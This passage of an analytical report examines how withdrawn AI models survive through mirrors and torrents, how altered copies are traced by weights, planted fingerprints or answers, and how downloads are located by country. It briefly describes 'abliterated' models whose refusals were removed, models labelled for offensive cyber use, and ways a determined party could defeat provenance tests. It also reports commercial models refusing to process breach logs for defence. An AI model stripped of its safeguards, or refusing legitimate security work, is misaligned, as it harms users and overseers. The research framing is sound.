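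Meta responded with takedown requests. One of them, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March, concerned a repository called llama-dl. The contractor had looked at a "representative number" of its forks (copies in other users' accounts) and believed that most of them also infringed Meta's rights. On that basis, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

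The 403 repositories removed by one notice can't be counted as copies of LLaMA, because llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere. Forking a repository on GitHub takes one click and doesn't run the script, and people could run the script without forking the repository. The figure therefore doesn't indicate how many people had the weights.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 without the toxicity testing that the company required, then deleted it within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people who had already downloaded the model re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The article concludes that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". This prediction is plausible, but it is based on a handful of re-uploads in the first week. The number of people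 who downloaded the original in those few hours is unknown.

A later withdrawal shows that mirrors can be copied from other re-uploads. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) removed the code, explaining that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". According to the description of the mirror *vibevoice-models*, the company deleted the largest version's weights from Hugging Face the same day. The mirror's files came from an earlier re-upload by the user aoi-ot. The uploader of another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, got the weights from Microsoft's ModelScope page. They argue that the MIT licence permits redistribution, and invite any rights holder who disagrees to complain to Hugging Face.

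The argument is probably right. The number of mirrors is also a poor measure of how many people had the files on the day of the withdrawal, because one person who saved them in time can supply any number of later mirrors.

### Image models after Civitai's bans

The best measurements come from image generators. Civitai is a hub where people share such models, mostly small add-on files that adapt a general image model to a particular style or subject. It tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and in May it banned models designed to imitate real people. Users had used many of these to make sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that payment companies had pressured the site, which also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe.

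Civitai gave the uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many as they could. For *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a 404 Media reporter used a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted, held by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. The list included a hash for each model, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The reporter entered data from the list into a lookup site that the archivists had built, and found links to over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. They had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for the person they imitated would not have found them.

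By these rough figures, about one in ten deleted models was back on a public hub within a few months. The true proportion was probably higher, because the method could find only copies that the archivists had listed. The estimate also excludes files that people kept privately.

Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs for image models that their makers openly advertised for prohibited uses, and had collected 23,947 by the end of May 2026. They report that 40.76% were mirrored across hubs, but they counted each copy on another hub as a separate model. If every model on one hub had exactly one mirror elsewhere, this method would give 50%, even though people had copied all of them. The percentage is therefore the share of listings that are copies, and a poor measure of the share of models that people have copied.

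CivArchive, a site set up to preserve access to models that Civitai and other hubs had removed, accounts for 8,318 of the 9,760 mirrored listings. It links to model files on other sites and stores none, and only 69% of its listings had a direct link to a file. It still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had banned. These make up 11.99% of CivArchive's listings and about 4% of the whole collection, though the study's abstract mistakenly gives 11.99% as their share of all the models.

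Wang and colleagues also found a wave of copying in April 2025, which had more new listings than any other month. CivArchive held 62% of them, and 79% of those dated from 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They call this a mass migration and suggest that the new policy influenced where developers published. The timing makes a connection likely, but CivArchive collects listings from other sites, so a single bulk import by its operators could produce the same spike without any developer moving. New uploads of such models to Civitai fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

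### Counting the computers in a swarm

The people sharing a torrent at any moment form its swarm. Seeders have the complete files and are passing them on, and the rest are still downloading. Many torrents use a tracker, a server that lists the computers taking part. A tracker typically reports the number of seeders and downloaders and supplies a random sample of addresses, perhaps 50 at a time.

A researcher who wants the full list has to keep asking. Early replies contain mostly new addresses, and later ones mostly repeats. Drawing one address at a time from a swarm of n computers, it takes on average about

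n × (ln n + 0.577)

draws to see every one. For 1,000 computers this comes to roughly 7,500 draws, or 150 replies of 50 addresses. People join and leave while the researcher is asking, so the finished list can include computers that were never connected at the same time.

Torrents can also work without a tracker. The participants' computers then share out the list among themselves in a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory with no central server. As The 8472 (2010), in *DHT Scrapes*, points out, no single computer in the DHT has the complete list, and adding up the partial lists would count many people several times. The proposed solution is a Bloom filter, here a row of 2,048 bits that all start at zero. Each participant's internet address determines two positions in the row, and the computer storing the record sets those bits to one. The same address always sets the same bits, so a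 researcher can collect the filters from many computers and combine them without counting anyone twice. If z bits are still zero at the end, the estimated size of the swarm is

ln(z / 2048) ÷ (2 × ln(1 − 1/2048)).

With 771 zeros, for instance, the estimate is about 1,000. An office with ten machines behind one internet address counts as one participant.

Even a perfect count of seeders covers only computers that are connected at the time. Suppose 5,000 people download a leaked model steadily over 30 days, and each leaves the program running for one day after finishing. On a typical day there will be about 5,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 167 seeders, while the number of complete copies rises towards 5,000. Two months later the swarm may be empty, although most of those people still have the files. The count also misses anyone who got the model from a mirror or a friend's hard disk. Many trackers also keep a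 running total of completed downloads. This is closer to the number of copies ever made, but it includes copies that have since been deleted.

### Pirate Face and LibreAGI

Some archivists now make torrents of models before anyone has withdrawn them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models from Hugging Face as magnet links (links that identify a torrent by a hash of its contents) and promises that they "can never be taken down". Each file comes with the SHA-256 hash that Hugging Face publishes for it, so users can check their copy against the hash without having to trust whoever sent it. According to the site, more than 669,000 models are eligible. Its trending list includes only models under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, so many of the copies it helps people make are lawful.

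The swarms are much smaller than the promise suggests. In a stored copy of the home page, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model with 497,000 downloads on Hugging Face, had one seeder. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 7.3 million downloads, had seven. The most seeders for any model listed was nine, for a small text classifier with no recorded downloads. The page also shows an unnamed model with "1,240 seeding", but this is part of an illustration, and the hash of a sample file next to it is the SHA-256 of the word "test".

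For now, Pirate Face relies heavily on Hugging Face. People using any of its torrents can also download the files directly from Hugging Face, and a model must already be there before anyone can submit it. If Hugging Face deleted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash now, the model's survival on Pirate Face would depend on one computer, which may be the site's own. Volunteers will also have to choose which models to keep, because storage is limited. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes, enough to fill more than a hundred 20-terabyte hard disks.

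LibreAGI, a members-only tracker, tries to influence this choice by giving members credit for sharing files. Seeding a model with only one remaining copy earns four times the usual rate. People join by application or invitation. According to *LibreAGI* (2026), its public catalogue listed 33 items on 30 November 2026, about 936 gigabytes in total. Thirty belonged to the Qwen family, and 23 were "abliterated", meaning that somebody had altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. The original repositories were all still on Hugging Face the next day, so the collection was a precaution against later deletion. Outsiders can read the catalogue but cannot join the swarms to count the peers.

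### The chance that one copy survives

People often say that a published model can never be removed, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose that 1,000 people have the files when the publisher withdraws them, and that each has a 0.5% chance of keeping them and sharing them again. The chance that a particular person does not is 0.995. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance that at least one does is

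1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.0067 ≈ 99.3%.

On average, five people would share the model again, and one is enough.

The chance depends heavily on the number of holders. It falls to 39% with 100 holders and to 5% with ten. It would be 1% for the hypothetical model with 10,000 downloads but only two lasting copies.

It also depends on holders acting independently, which is doubtful because they have reasons in common. Suppose people forget half of all models and never share them again, but still care about the other half, and each holder of those has a 1% chance of sharing the model again. The average holder's chance is still 0.5%, but about half of all models disappear, however many people had them.

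Copies can also depend on the same host. Wang and colleagues followed CivArchive's links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 files in 942 repositories, all uploaded by 424 accounts. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 file names. One decision by Hugging Face could remove all of these copies, although the uploaders may have kept their own.

Coordination can have the opposite effect. LibreAGI's extra credit gives members a reason to step in when a model is down to its last copy, and Civitai's users began archiving because they heard a ban was coming. In such groups, announcing a withdrawal makes each holder more likely to share the model, so a few dozen committed people may preserve it better than thousands who don't care whether it survives.

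Civitai's deletions allow a rough comparison. At 0.5% per holder, the formula gives a 10% chance of re-sharing for a model with 21 holders. Some of the deleted models imitated little-known internet personalities and may well have had about that many holders. But models with hundreds of mostly uninterested holders could also produce the same 10%, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. They do suggest that survival is far from guaranteed for obscure models. A famous model such as LLaMA surely had so many holders that no realistic amount of shared behaviour among them would have eliminated every copy.

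### What takedowns still achieve

A takedown can make a model harder to find even if copies survive. Before Civitai's ban in May 2025, someone could type a celebrity's name into the site and download a model of her. 404 Media found that afterwards they had to know about the archivists' lookup site and follow its link to a page called something like "Test model". A determined person can do this in minutes, but casual users may never learn that the lookup site exists. The ban also removed the models from Civitai itself, which an earlier 404 Media article called a critical resource for making nonconsensual content.

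Larger models are also harder to re-upload. Civitai's add-on files are small enough to re-upload in batches, and the archivists had a program to do it. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need a week to upload GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes once. People who want a very large model after a withdrawal will therefore depend on the few holders with fast connections and spare storage, and a notice to those holders' hosting companies may limit access for a while.

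Copies from strangers are also riskier. The two Mir2k models described earlier were advertised as "uncensored" and carried a Windows trojan. Anyone looking for a withdrawn model faces the same danger unless they have the original hash to check the copy against.

How much delay a takedown causes depends on the hub. Hugging Face left some of the re-uploaded Civitai models online for nearly five months despite several removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), and some were still accessible after it began removing them. Hubs also enforce their rules unevenly. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, that was labelled in its title as abliterated "for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same person's other abliterated GLM-5.3 was still there,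 although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another developer's version, described on the hub as built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still available. Removing one of several nearly equivalent models probably prevents very little use.

These effects are hard to measure. Wang and colleagues found that models listed on CivArchive had an average of 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 on Civitai. But CivArchive holds no files, and its figures may carry over counts from the sites it links to, including downloads from before a ban, so the gap may not mean that banned models become more popular. Comparing downloads before and after a takedown would require the original counter, which the takedown deletes, and the counters of every re-upload. Even that would not show how often people used the models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which examined image models that imitate real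 people, notes that hubs cannot supply statistics on the abusive images people make, because users download the models and run them on their own machines.

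## How a renamed or altered copy is recognised

Hashes, also known as checksums, matched the re-uploaded Civitai models to the deleted ones because nobody had altered the files. Changing a single weight changes about half of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 checksum, so the new checksum does not show how small the edit was. A checksum therefore cannot distinguish a lightly retrained or quantised copy of GLM-5.2 from an unrelated model. Converting a model to another file format or splitting it into a different number of files can also change the checksums, even if every weight stays the same. To recognise an altered copy, an investigator needs evidence that survives such changes. Which evidence they can use depends on whether they can see the model's public page, its weights or its answers.

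### What uploaders declare

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent in the base_model tag and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantisation or an adapter (a small add-on file). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. IBM's original has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantisations. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

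The tag is voluntary, and nobody knows how many derivatives lack it. Uploaders normally enter it in the model card, the page that documents a model, and Laufer and colleagues found a card for only 67% of models. The number without a card, about 610,000, only roughly indicates how incomplete the records are, because some of these are original models with no parent to declare, while some models with a card omit the parent. Counting the missing tags would first require identifying the undeclared derivatives by other means.

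Statistics on derivatives have the same gap. Lambert and Brand credit Qwen with 69% of new derivatives, but they count only models whose uploaders declared a parent. They also exclude models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged in formats such as GGUF.

The tags naming a model's parent are probably least complete for unauthorised copies, because an uploader who knows that the parent's licence forbids the new model has a reason not to name the parent. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, for example from Meta's Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0, and that some of these changes depart from the parent's terms. The uploaders in those cases had named the parent.

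### The Solar dispute

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows. The similarity is 100% if the arrows point the same way and zero if they are at right angles.

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, used this measure to accuse Upstage, another Korean company, of copying a Chinese model. According to KoreaTechDesk, he compared Upstage's Solar Open 100B with Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air and found 96.8% similarity between their LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a model. He suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage had entered Solar in a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch, and Digital Today reported that one of the five teams would be eliminated that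 month.

Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. This evidence came from the accused company, but a consistent record of such a large training run would be hard to invent. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the internet company Kakao, also wrote that Solar was not derived from GLM.

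The accusation rested on a weak figure. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original similarity as 0.99, the company explains that LayerNorm weights in many models stay positive and close together even after training. Unrelated models can therefore have very similar LayerNorm weights. For two long, unrelated lists of numbers with the same average m and standard deviation s, the cosine similarity is roughly

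m² ÷ (m² + s²).

If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the similarity is 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or about 96%. Subtracting each list's average first would reduce it to about zero. Sionic AI now accepts that its figure means little without a baseline from other pairs of models. The best remaining evidence in the dispute is the training record, which favours Upstage.

### Testing for a shared starting point

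Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights, while those who fine-tune a model start with its existing weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes as its null hypothesis that the two models being compared started from independent random weights, and the test assumes this until the evidence contradicts it.

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Their order is an accident of the random start, so there is no reason for unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in an unrelated one. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order. For two models with the same architecture, the steps are:

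1. Take the same table of weights from the same layer of each model, with one row per hidden unit.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one table and every row of the other.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's.
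5. Convert r into a p-value, and combine the p-values from all layers.

Suppose a layer has only five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2 and 3 with their counterparts but swaps units 4 and 5. The squared differences between the paired unit numbers add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. If the models were independent, all 120 possible pairings would be equally likely. Only five of them, the perfect pairing and the four that swap one pair of neighbouring units, give an r of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5 ÷ 120, or about 0.042.

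Independent models would produce such an orderly pairing about 4% of the time. The probability that these two models are independent is a different figure, which also depends on the other evidence. If a second layer gave the same result, Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining p-values, would lower the 4% to about 1.3%.

Real models have far more units and layers, so the p-values for related models are extremely small. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the architecture of Llama's 7-billion-weight version, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the examples they list, p-values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for related pairs, about the smallest number a computer's usual format can hold, and between 0.16 and 0.88 for independent pairs. The test worked even after heavy fine-tuning. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers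 had trained a descendant of Llama 2 until the additional training came to 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of Llama 2's own training.

If the test's assumptions hold, the investigator's choice of threshold sets the false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.001 would wrongly flag about one in a thousand pairs of independent models as related. Quantisation should make little difference, because rounding barely changes the direction of a row of thousands of numbers, but this is inferred from how the test works, not from measured error rates.

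The test also gave a p-value below the same limit for Llama 2-70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, which confirmed that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The p-value alone was not enough for that conclusion, because it can show that two models share an origin but not which is the parent or whether both descend from a third. An investigator also needs release dates or other records. Under this definition, a distilled model counts as independent if it began from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from another model's answers.

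A second version of the test can compare models with different architectures and is harder to defeat by disguising a copy. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Its results behave like p-values, but without a mathematical guarantee. As a check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. One result was 0.027, which an investigator using the conventional threshold of 0.05 would have mistaken for evidence of a relationship. Related pairs score much lower, so a far stricter threshold would avoid this error while missing few related pairs.

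### Fingerprints planted before release

Investigators often cannot get a suspected copy's weights because a company runs the model behind a website or an API. Developers can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release, usually a response that nobody else would know to look for. In Instructional Fingerprinting, an older method, the developer trains the model to answer a few secret prompts with a fixed key. For comparison, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an eight-prompt version of this method in *The Shape of Ownership*, and counted a suspected copy as a descendant if it returned the key even once.

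Published results conflict on whether such fingerprints survive ordinary changes to a model. *DNF* (2026) and *KinGuard* (2026), which each propose a new method, both report that fine-tuning completely erased an older fingerprint called Chain & Hash (*DNF* calls it HashChain). But their results for Instructional Fingerprinting differ. In *DNF*'s tests, it kept a 100% success rate after fine-tuning and was fairly resistant to merging. In *KinGuard*'s tests, a variant of Instructional Fingerprinting became unreliable after fine-tuning, and merging the model with a mathematics model quickly erased it. Heavier retraining may explain part of the difference, since *KinGuard*'s tests used two passes through datasets of up to 52,000 examples, while *DNF*'s used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets.

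Sun and colleagues train a model to end its answers on a chosen subject with certain sentence structures, instead of training it to give a secret reply. The developer chooses the subject, such as mathematics, and a set of structures, which is kept private. The structures are defined by how the parts of a sentence's meaning relate, not by particular words. Another model writes answers whose concluding sentences have these structures. The developer discards the answers that don't fit and fine-tunes the model on an equal mix of the remaining answers and ordinary text.

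To check a suspect later, the developer asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that have a planted structure. Models without the fingerprint sometimes produce one by chance, at a rate that the researchers put at no more than 2.95%. To keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand, they calculate a threshold of

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22. The suspect has to exceed this, so it takes at least 23 matches out of 100.

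The test detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of fingerprinted model and test condition, including quantised, pruned and further fine-tuned versions, and gave no false positives on models without it. The fingerprint also survived distillation when only 5% of the new model's training data concerned the chosen subject. But these results come from small models, and Sun and colleagues assume that anyone trying to remove the fingerprint does not know the private structures.

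A developer cannot add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same files, so a fingerprint can identify the model but not the download that a copy came from. Fingerprints are more promising for tracing leaks, because a developer who shares weights privately could mark each recipient's copy differently.

Developers show little sign of using such methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the technical reports for 16 prominent open models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, and found that none mentions any method for establishing a model's provenance. Some developers may have planted fingerprints without announcing them, since a secret fingerprint is harder to remove.

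### Recognising a model by its answers

Without a planted fingerprint, an investigator who can only query the suspect model has to look for resemblances that training happened to leave. As in the Solar dispute, a raw comparison can mislead. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models' next-token predictions differed, and found that Llama 2 was closer to the first Llama, which was trained independently, than to CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

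Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, obtain a baseline from control models, which are similar in purpose to the possible parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. Their test works as follows:

1. Give the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and the controls, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation.
2. Record the first token of each model's answer.
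3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control.
5. Conclude that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if the evidence rejects every one of these hypotheses.

Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the possible parent 42% of the time and with the closest of ten controls 36% of the time. The average of the two rates is 39%. The usual test statistic for comparing two proportions is the difference divided by its standard error:

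z = (0.42 − 0.36) ÷ √(2 × 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.75.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. If the suspect agreed with both models equally often, the random choice of prompts would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. Running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers use stricter thresholds for some of them. To limit the overall chance of a false positive to 5%, they set the strictest threshold at 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005. The p-value for the closest control is below even that, and the other nine are smaller still, so the test would identify the suspect as derived from the possible parent.

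The p-value accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts. It could also be low because two developers independently trained medical models on similar texts and ended up with similar answers. Using more prompts can therefore produce more false positives. When Nikolić and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 on a collection of 531 small models, the share of derived models they detected rose from 56% to 77%. But the share of their positive findings that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because the larger sample also revealed slight resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls matters even more. When they used only four controls, picked at random from this collection, fewer than 10% of the positive findings were correct.

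With 3,000 prompts and the full set of controls, the test detected 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of its positive findings were correct. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reran a version of the test on 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled ones. With false alarms allowed for 1% of unrelated pairs, the test detected 81.6% of related pairs when every model received the bare prompt, but only 19.4% when chat models received it in their usual chat format. People normally deploy chat models with that formatting, so the lower figure better indicates how the test would perform on a real service.

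Zhang and colleagues propose identifying a copy by the mistakes it shares with its parent model. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and select 40 on which the parent tends to choose the same wrong option, whatever order the options are in. They exclude questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. They then put each question to the suspect model with the options in four different orders and count how many of the 160 answers match the parent's mistakes. Scholars of old manuscripts similarly use shared errors to work out which text a scribe copied.

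At the same 1% false-alarm rate, this method detected 86 of 98 related pairs (87.8%). The figure pools all kinds of alteration, so it does not show whether merging, for example, hides a model better than quantisation does. It is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the detection threshold using the same pairs they scored, whereas an investigator would have to set it in advance. The researchers advise against using a score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

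An answer-based test can give exact p-values if the developer knows the order of the model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that language models tend to memorise later texts better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, how well an independent model memorised each text should be unrelated to their order. But developers may be reluctant to disclose their data because of copyright or competition. The tests also require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

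### From one suspect to a whole hub

These tests work best when someone already has a suspect model and a possible parent to compare it with. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the relationships on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with potentially thousands of new models to add every day. Testing Laufer and colleagues' 1.86 million models against a single possible parent would take one comparison per model, and testing every model against every other would take about 1.7 trillion comparisons.

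At this scale, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false matches. Suppose a parent has 1,000 undeclared descendants among the 1.86 million models, and the test of shared mistakes performs as well as it did in the study. The test would flag 878 of the descendants and about 18,600 unrelated models, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models would be real descendants. An investigator could then check the flagged models with a weight-based test, since the hub has their files.

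Casper and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Existing methods mostly assume that a model has one parent, so they handle merged models poorly and cannot measure how much each parent contributed. Comparing models with different architectures is also difficult. Deliberate disguise is another problem, because Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested only models whose makers were not trying to evade detection. Someone who knows how a test works, and will accept some extra effort or loss of quality, may well be able to weaken its evidence, so the published detection rates probably overstate how often the tests would catch a determined evader.

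### Copies that nobody can test

All of these methods require access to the suspected copy's files or outputs. If an intelligence agency downloads a Qwen model, fine-tunes it on classified documents and runs it on an isolated network, outsiders have access to neither, so the agency does not need to disguise the model and a better test would not identify it.

A leaked document written by the model would probably not give investigators enough output to identify it. They could not ask the model the 40 multiple-choice questions or give it a developer's secret prompts. The document would also contain much less text than the training-order tests need, and the agency's staff might have edited it. If an insider let investigators question the model, a test could show that it descends from Qwen. Many public models also descend from Qwen, so the evidence that the agency has a copy would be the insider's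 account of where the model was running.

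## Three meanings of geographic spread

In July 2026 Hugging Face ran a copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in to its systems. According to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, it did so because commercial American models had refused to process the logs, which contained live attack code. A table headed "downloads by country" might list this copy under the country of its developer (China), of its user (the United States) or of the servers it ran on.

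A table of open-weight models by country can show where a model's developer is based, where the downloader's connection appears to be, or where the model runs. The best-known rankings all use the developer's location, but readers can easily mistake them for rankings of who has the copies.

### Where the developer is based

Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese-made models took 17.1% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, and American-made ones 15.8%. They classified models by the country where the organisation that released them had its headquarters, so a student in Nairobi who downloads Qwen adds to China's share.

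More than half of the downloads in this ranking are not assigned to any country. Individual uploaders, whom the researchers did not locate for privacy reasons, account for 33.8%, and groups that exist online or across borders for another 23.8%. The second category includes lmstudio-community, the large repackaging group, so downloads of its quantised Qwen models do not count as Chinese. China's lead over the United States is only 1.3 percentage points, and assigning even a small part of the unassigned 57.6% could widen or reverse it. The ranking also depends on the period, as the same method gives the United States 27.5% and China 6.3% over all the years since June 2020.

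Lambert and Brand also classify developers by headquarters. Their totals by March 2026 are 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. They avoid the problem of unlocated uploaders by tracking only selected developers, but some of their labels are debatable. They count Hugging Face's own SmolLM models as European, although the company is American with French founders, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American. Relabelling both would still leave Chinese models ahead, because Europe's total of 163 million is much smaller than China's lead.

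Their figures from OpenRouter also classify models by the developer's region. Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. If a firm in Texas pays an American hosting company to run Qwen for it, that traffic counts as Chinese. Their data on derivatives likewise use the region of the original model's developer. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. These shares reflect which models people build on, so a European developer who fine-tunes Qwen adds to the Chinese figure.

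In August 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC that Chinese-developed models had received 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. Hugging Face had published the same percentage in March, so either the share had not changed in five months or he was repeating an old figure. The percentage reflects where the models were developed, not where the people downloading them live, and most people in China cannot reach the site directly.

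### From an internet address to a country

To find out where downloaders are, someone has to look at the requests themselves. Each request carries the internet address of the machine that sent it, because the hub needs to know where to send the reply. The usual way to turn this address into a country works as follows:

1. Five regional registries hand out blocks of addresses to network operators, such as internet providers and cloud companies, and record a country for each block.
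2. Geolocation companies copy these records into a database. A record may give only the country where the operator is registered, so the companies also use lists in which operators state where they use each block.
3. They can check the result by timing. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a machine answers a test computer in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away, whatever the registry's record says.
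4. The hub looks up the sender's address in the database and adds the request to that country's total.

The method usually gets the country right for an ordinary home connection, but it locates the machine that contacted the hub, which may be far from the person who wanted the model.

Hugging Face, ModelScope and the operators of mirrors each have the IP addresses behind requests to their own sites. A downloader's internet provider can normally see a connection to the hub, but encryption hides which model the person downloaded. The request logs that Hugging Face sells to publishers include countries, so a developer could break down requests for its own models by country.

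Very little of this information is public. According to Hugging Face's spring review, people mostly use models and datasets from their own region. The company must have compared users' locations with developers' to reach this finding, but the review's text does not give download shares by users' country. Longpre and colleagues worked with anonymised totals and did not examine who was downloading.

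A published breakdown by country could also misplace users. A virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, and the hub receives only that server's address. A bank with offices in thirty countries may send all its web traffic through a gateway in London, so all its downloads would appear British. If a researcher in Brazil downloads a model to a rented cloud machine in Virginia, the download appears American. Because so many automated tests run on cloud machines, a map of raw downloads could largely show where data centres are.

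When an organisation downloads a model once and copies it internally, the log also doesn't show where the other copies are. Dragonfly, a free program that distributes large files among many machines, can now fetch models directly from Hugging Face and ModelScope. One machine requests the model from the hub and passes each piece on to the others as soon as it arrives. Dragonfly's *P2P accelerated AI model downloads* (2026) gives the example of a 130-gigabyte model needed on 200 machines. Downloading it separately to each machine would take 26 terabytes from the hub, while Dragonfly takes about 130 gigabytes, or 99.5% less. The hub's log shows one machine in one country, even if the other 199 are elsewhere.

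### Access from mainland China

Address data are least reliable for China. Users in the Hugging Face forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China* report that the main site was blocked in 2023 and that the separate address for its online demonstrations later became unreachable too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company called the ban "regrettable".

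Chinese alternatives to Hugging Face were uneven at first. ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* reports that a search for "Llama" returned about 200 results on Gitee, a large Chinese code-sharing site, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Alibaba had launched its own hub, ModelScope, in November 2022.

Switching between sources takes little effort. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, the manual for the MindNLP software library, shows how to fetch a model from ModelScope by adding one option to the line of code that loads it. Some programs choose a mirror for the user. pyVideoTrans, which downloads AI models as it needs them, uses a Chinese mirror of Hugging Face by default because mainland users could not reach the original. Its developers warn that the mirror has become unstable and often refuses requests when it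 receives too many.

What Hugging Face can see of a mainland user depends on the route:

- If the user downloads from ModelScope, Hugging Face sees nothing.
- If a mirror already has the files, Hugging Face sees at most the mirror's original request. If the mirror passes on each request as it comes, Hugging Face sees them all, but from the mirror's address.
- If the user has a VPN, Hugging Face sees a request from whichever country the VPN's server is in.

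Some VPN users have official permission. According to ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet*, the Chinese government keeps a list of approved tools that let foreign businesses and others visit blocked sites, and that almost certainly let the government monitor what they send. Chinese AI companies must have similar access, since they upload their models to Hugging Face.

A count of Chinese addresses in Hugging Face's logs would therefore be far too low, and nobody could correct it without data from ModelScope and the mirrors. The missing data also affects rankings by developer, and Lambert and Brand list ModelScope's traffic among the omissions from their figures. If Chinese users favour Chinese models, as the spring review's finding about regions suggests, including ModelScope would raise the share of Chinese-made models further. Adding the two hubs' totals would be meaningful only if both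 counted downloads the same way.

### Scanning for model servers

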